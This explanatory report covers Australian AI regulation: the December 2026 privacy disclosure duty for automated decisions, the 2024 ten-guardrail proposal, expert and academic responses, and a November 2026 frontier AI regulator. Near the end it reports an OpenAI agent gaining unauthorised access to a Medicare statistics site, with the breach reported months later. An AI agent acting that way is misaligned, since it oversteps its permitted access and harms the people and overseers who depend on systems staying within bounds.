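From 10 December 2026, a 2024 amendment to the Commonwealth Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose some automated decisions in their privacy policies. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision making* sets out three conditions that must all be met for the duty to apply: the organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it; the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests; and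 the program uses personal information about that person.

The policy must then state what kinds of personal information the programs use, what kinds of decisions they make alone, and what kinds they help people make, according to Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making*. The national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), says in its guidelines *APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025) that the duty covers every decision made from 10 December, even if the organisation set up the program or collected the information earlier.

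The boundaries are less clear. The OAIC asked for views on them in its *ADM Issues Paper* (May 2026) and planned to issue detailed guidance by September. One of the paper's fictional edge cases is a discriminatory targeted job advertisement, much like an example Weatherall gave in 2020. Someone who never sees an advertisement may miss out on a job, but it is debatable whether choosing who sees it is a decision that significantly affects them.

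The duty fills part of the gap she described in that interview, because firms will have to reveal something about how they use people's data. It also avoids two problems her team met in New South Wales. Disclosure is compulsory, and an organisation is not exempt just because a person makes the final decision or because the program is not AI. Even spreadsheet formulae can count, according to Thomsons' *Opening the black box*.

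But the duty applies only to the agencies and organisations that the Commonwealth Act regulates, as MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* notes. That Act generally does not cover state agencies or councils, so the duty will reveal few, if any, of the 275 systems on the Ombudsman's list. The duty also does not create a central register or require anyone to test a system.

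The new disclosure duty will not tell people much about their own cases either. A bank that scores loan applicants will have to state in its privacy policy that it uses, say, income and repayment history to help decide on credit, but the duty does not require it to tell a rejected applicant what the score was or how much it mattered. The Senate committee wanted people to have a right to ask for meaningful information about how automated decisions are made, according to techpartner.news' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*, but a privacy policy written for all customers does not provide that.

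## The AI Expert Group and the mandatory guardrails proposal

About a month before she gave evidence to the New South Wales inquiry, Weatherall joined a federal panel considering the wider question of what organisations should have to do before they build or use AI that could seriously harm people. The Australian Government had consulted on AI regulation in 2023, and most submitters said voluntary ethics principles were no longer enough for high-risk uses. In January 2024 the government promised to consider mandatory rules and to appoint a temporary group of experts.

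The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024) names the 12 members of the AI Expert Group, who first met on 2 February and were to serve until 30 June. Their task was to advise the department on transparency, testing and accountability, including options for guardrails in high-risk settings.

### Who shaped the proposal

The members included Toby Walsh, an AI researcher; Terri Janke, an authority on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property; and Aurélie Jacquet, who chaired the national committee on AI standards. Four of the 12 had ties to one research network, ADM+S. Weatherall, Nicolas Suzor and Jeannie Paterson belonged to it, and Bill Simpson-Young ran the Gradient Institute, which collaborates with it. The announcement did not describe any member as working for a company that sells AI models.

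Accounts of the group's role in the proposal differ. ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024) says in one place that the group assisted the department and in another that it led the proposal's development. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says it developed the guardrails "in consultation with" the group, and it also drew on earlier consultations and on talks with industry, academics and community groups. The department's account is probably more reliable on who decided the contents, because the department published the proposal under its own name and ADM+S had a reason to stress its members' role. Neither account attributes a particular clause to Weatherall or any other member.

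### What would count as high-risk

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, in September 2024. The department argued that many existing laws bind the organisations that use AI but not those that build it, and usually apply only after someone has been harmed. It wanted duties that would apply earlier, without burdening low-risk uses such as planning parcel deliveries or monitoring the weather.

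Most high-risk AI would be classified that way because of how people use it. An organisation would consider the risk to a person's human rights, health, safety or legal position, including access to services such as housing and finance. It would also consider harm to groups, such as First Nations people, and to the economy, the environment and the rule of law. Then it would judge how severe and widespread the harm could be. Facial recognition, for example, would not be high-risk when used to unlock a phone, but probably would be when used to decide whether someone can get a government service.

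The European Union and Canada had instead listed high-risk uses in their legislation or draft legislation. A list is easier to follow, but it can include harmless uses and miss new dangerous ones. Broad principles avoid both problems, but they let each company judge the risk of its own product, and the company would save money by concluding that the risk is low. The department asked the public which approach it preferred.

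A model could also be classed as high-risk because it was general-purpose, meaning that people can use or adapt it for many tasks. The department was inconsistent about which general-purpose models it meant to cover. In one passage it limited the category to advanced, highly capable models, and in another it proposed to apply the guardrails to all of them. Under the broader proposal, a small model that a student can run on a laptop might carry the same duties as the most powerful systems. The department asked whether to set a threshold based on the computation used in training, and suggested 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

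### The ten guardrails and a hiring tool

An organisation that develops or deploys high-risk AI would have to:

1. set up and publish a process that makes clear who is accountable for compliance;
2. identify risks and reduce them;
3. secure the system and check the quality and origin of its data;
4. test the system before release and monitor it afterwards;
5. make sure that people can understand the system, oversee it and step in;
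6. tell people when AI helps to decide something about them, when they are dealing with AI, and when AI has produced what they see;
7. give affected people a way to complain or challenge a result;
8. share information about the system with the other organisations involved in it;
9. keep records that outsiders can use to check compliance;
10. assess the system against the guardrails and certify that it complies.

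A software company might build a tool that scores job applicants from their CVs and sell it to a supermarket chain. The department gave automated CV scanning as an example of high-risk AI because it can shut people out of work and discriminate against particular groups.

The software company is the developer. If it trained the tool on the CVs of people employers had hired, it must record where those CVs came from and check them for bias. It must test the tool with measures that suit the tool's purpose, for example by comparing how accurately it scores men and women. It must also design the tool so that a recruiter can understand a score and overrule it, and explain the tool's limits to the supermarket chain. Before selling the tool, it must complete the assessment required by the tenth guardrail.

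The supermarket chain, as the deployer, must assign someone to oversee the tool, train its recruiters to interpret the scores, tell applicants that AI is involved and give them a way to complain. Suppose a recruiter notices that hardly any applicants with career breaks are getting interviews. The chain must report the problem to the software company, which has a continuing duty to refine the tool. If the chain instead retrains the tool on its own hiring records, it may have to arrange a new assessment. It might also become a developer, because the department had not decided how far a deployer could adapt a system before taking on a developer's duties.

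These rules would help a rejected applicant more than the privacy disclosure duty that starts in December 2026. The chain would have to tell her that AI played a part in the decision and give her enough information to make a complaint worthwhile. The guardrails would not entitle her to the job or to compensation, so she would still have to rely on discrimination law for a remedy.

One objection is that the tenth guardrail leaves too much to self-assessment. The department said that developers, outside assessors or government bodies could carry out the assessment, and acknowledged that Australia might not have enough qualified assessors at first. The software company might therefore choose the fairness measure, run the test and certify the result. The duty to keep records reduces this problem only if a regulator has the staff and a reason to examine the test later. The European approach, which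 Weatherall examined in her working paper on standards, is open to the same objection.

### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The department did not choose a legal route. It described three.

The government could add the guardrails to existing laws, one area at a time. Businesses and regulators already know these laws, and each regulator could adapt the duties to its own industry. But some regulators would move faster than others, and many of these laws do not cover developers. In the illustration, a change to employment law might bind the supermarket chain but not the company that built the tool.

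Alternatively, Parliament could pass framework legislation that defined high-risk AI and the guardrails once for the whole economy. These definitions would have no force until other laws referred to them, and existing regulators would enforce those laws. Companies would face more consistent wording, but the gaps in those regulators' powers would remain.

The last option was an AI Act that applied directly to developers and deployers, with either a new regulator or an existing one given wider powers. It could exempt products that are already subject to equivalent rules, such as medical devices. The department expected this option to give the most consistent coverage, though setting up a regulator would take time and money, and a badly drafted Act could duplicate existing duties.

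### Weatherall's response and the ADM+S submissions

In comments that ADM+S published on 6 September, Weatherall said she was "really pleased" that the paper was open for discussion. She approved of the government's recognition that Australia has to use AI responsibly to get the most benefit from it. She did not endorse a legal route in these comments.

She and her colleagues did so in their submission to the four-week consultation. The government had published 275 submissions by 17 October, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024). APO lists the ADM+S submission, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Angus, Bailo and colleagues, 2024), among Weatherall's publications. In it, she and her colleagues called the guardrails an incomplete answer to the risks of AI but an important step that Australia could take immediately. They agreed with the department that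 most current law provides remedies after harm occurs and rarely requires organisations to prevent it.

They wanted an AI Act, with possible exemptions for some heavily regulated industries. They also saw a case for stricter standards in the public sector, which the government could apply to itself immediately. They cited the government's commitment to set an example, which is a good reason after Robodebt because people can rarely switch to another welfare agency.

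The group also wanted it to be easy to change details such as the definition of high-risk AI and the content of each guardrail. It suggested putting these in disallowable instruments, which are binding rules that a minister or agency makes under an Act and that either house of Parliament can reject. The proposal addresses the kind of rigidity that Weatherall had criticised in trade treaties, but it also moves power from Parliament to the executive. A government could use such an instrument to remove hiring tools from the high-risk category, and the change would stand unless either house disallowed it in time.

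A central AI body, either a regulator or a commission, would have the main job of keeping the rules up to date. It would also impose the guardrails across the public sector. Angus and colleagues accepted that this body might not need to be permanent. Like Angus and colleagues, the Australian Academy of Science recommended an AI Act in its *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024).

Weatherall advised on the proposal and then joined a public response to it. She could use the response to argue for choices the department had left open, but it is not an independent endorsement of the panel's work.

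She also led the ADM+S submission to the Senate's inquiry into adopting AI, consolidating contributions from researchers across the centre. Her co-authors included Jake Goldenfein and Christine Parker, both law academics at the University of Melbourne, and the regulation scholar Fiona Haines. The Senate committee later recommended regulating high-risk uses of AI.

### The case for relying on existing law

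In its interim report of August 2025, the Productivity Commission disagreed with the guardrails approach, arguing that existing law is mostly sufficient and that AI-specific rules should be a last resort. It wanted the government to pause work on the guardrails while looking for gaps in the law. In 2024 the department had cited an earlier Commission inquiry to support regulating AI according to risk, so the two disagreed mainly about how much of that risk existing law already covers.

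The Commission's position is reasonable for the hiring tool. An employer that rejects women because they are women breaks discrimination law whether a manager or a computer makes the choice. A second set of duties would cost money, and small businesses would find it hardest to keep the records. The department had anticipated part of this argument in 2024, when it pointed out that people often cannot use their existing rights because they cannot find out what a system did or prove that it harmed them. Amending existing laws could solve that problem too, but only if the government finishes the work.

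Some business groups shared the Commission's preference for existing law, but others were open to new rules. In its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), AIIA, the information technology industry's association, supported clear, risk-based rules, provided they were flexible enough to allow innovation.

### The National AI Plan drops the guardrails

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall replied the same day in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (2025). According to them, the plan confirmed that the government would not introduce the mandatory guardrails. Instead, it would rely on existing law and make changes case by case, with help from a new A$30 million AI Safety Institute. They linked this decision to the plan's main goal of attracting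 investment in data centres, which is easier if the legal system changes little.

They argued that the decision was out of step with public opinion, since more than 75% of Australians want AI regulation. That figure shows demand for some kind of regulation, but not necessarily for these ten guardrails or an AI Act.

They also argued that Australia was out of step with other countries. The European Union had banned the riskiest AI systems and was working on its rules for high-risk ones, and South Korea, Japan, Brazil and China had rules for risks specific to AI. Their Canadian example was weaker because the rules they cited apply only to federal government systems, and Canada's proposed AI law, one of the models for the 2024 proposal, had lapsed in January 2025.

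Their best argument concerned the government's unfinished law reform. They listed privacy, consumer protection, automated government decisions after Robodebt, copyright, and a digital duty of care, which would require online services to take steps to prevent harm to their users. If existing law is supposed to replace the guardrails, the government has to update it, and the plan did not explain when or how it would. This argument should matter even to people who share the Productivity Commission's dislike of AI-specific rules.

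Goldenfein and colleagues also criticised the plan for offering workers retraining instead of protecting their existing conditions, and for barely mentioning how much water data centres use. But they approved of parts of it on sustainability, safety and sharing the benefits, and thought its success would depend on whether the government acted on it.

### From general guardrails to frontier AI

The government changed course in July 2026, when the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. According to ACS's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft the standards, and the government expected to introduce legislation in early 2027. The announcement mainly concerned data centres' energy use and payment for creative workers.

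Ministers then listed their safety priorities, which Fraser (2026), an ADM+S colleague of Weatherall, summarised. The list included a digital duty of care, further privacy reform, consumer risks and a framework for automated decisions in government. Weatherall and her co-authors had described a backlog of five items seven months earlier, including these four, and the government was already working on the fifth, copyright. Several of these reforms had been under discussion for years, so the overlap does not show that Weatherall and her co-authors influenced the list.

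A security incident then led to a more specific plan. In June an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little human supervision, had gained unauthorised access to a statistics site for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI reported the breach about three months later by emailing a generic public inbox, according to So's *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (2026). The government commissioned a rapid review, which made 18 recommendations. One was to consider requiring AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations and announced an AI safety regulator, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

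AI companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, identify and reduce major risks from their models, tell the government about cyber incidents, allow independent assessment, publish and maintain safety and security frameworks, and adapt as the standards change. The regulator could impose heavy penalties.

The duties apply to frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. The government defines these companies as the developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The scope is much narrower than in 2024, though some of the duties are stricter.

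| | September 2024 proposal | November 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Frontier AI companies |
| What brings AI within the rules | A risky use, or a general-purpose model | A highly advanced model |
| Who checks compliance | The developer, an outside assessor or a government body | Independent assessors examine the models |
| Reporting of incidents | Deployers tell developers | Companies tell the government |
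| People affected by a decision | Organisations must inform them and handle complaints | No such duty among the six |
| Enforcement | Depends on the legal route | A new regulator with heavy penalties |

The 2024 proposal would also have covered frontier developers, requiring them to search their models for dangerous capabilities and tell the government when they trained the most powerful models. The new plan revives part of that proposal and strengthens it, mainly by requiring independent assessment. For these companies, that requirement answers the earlier objection about self-assessment.

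The new plan does little for the applicant whom the hiring tool rejected. The supermarket chain would have no duties under it, and the software company would have duties only if it also developed frontier models. If the tool ran on another company's frontier model, assessors would examine that model for major risks, but they might never look at how the tool scored people with career breaks. She would have to rely on existing law and on reforms the government has not finished.

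The new regulator resembles the central AI body in the ADM+S submission, although that body would have covered high-risk AI in general and applied the guardrails across the public sector. Weatherall does not appear to have commented publicly on the November announcement.
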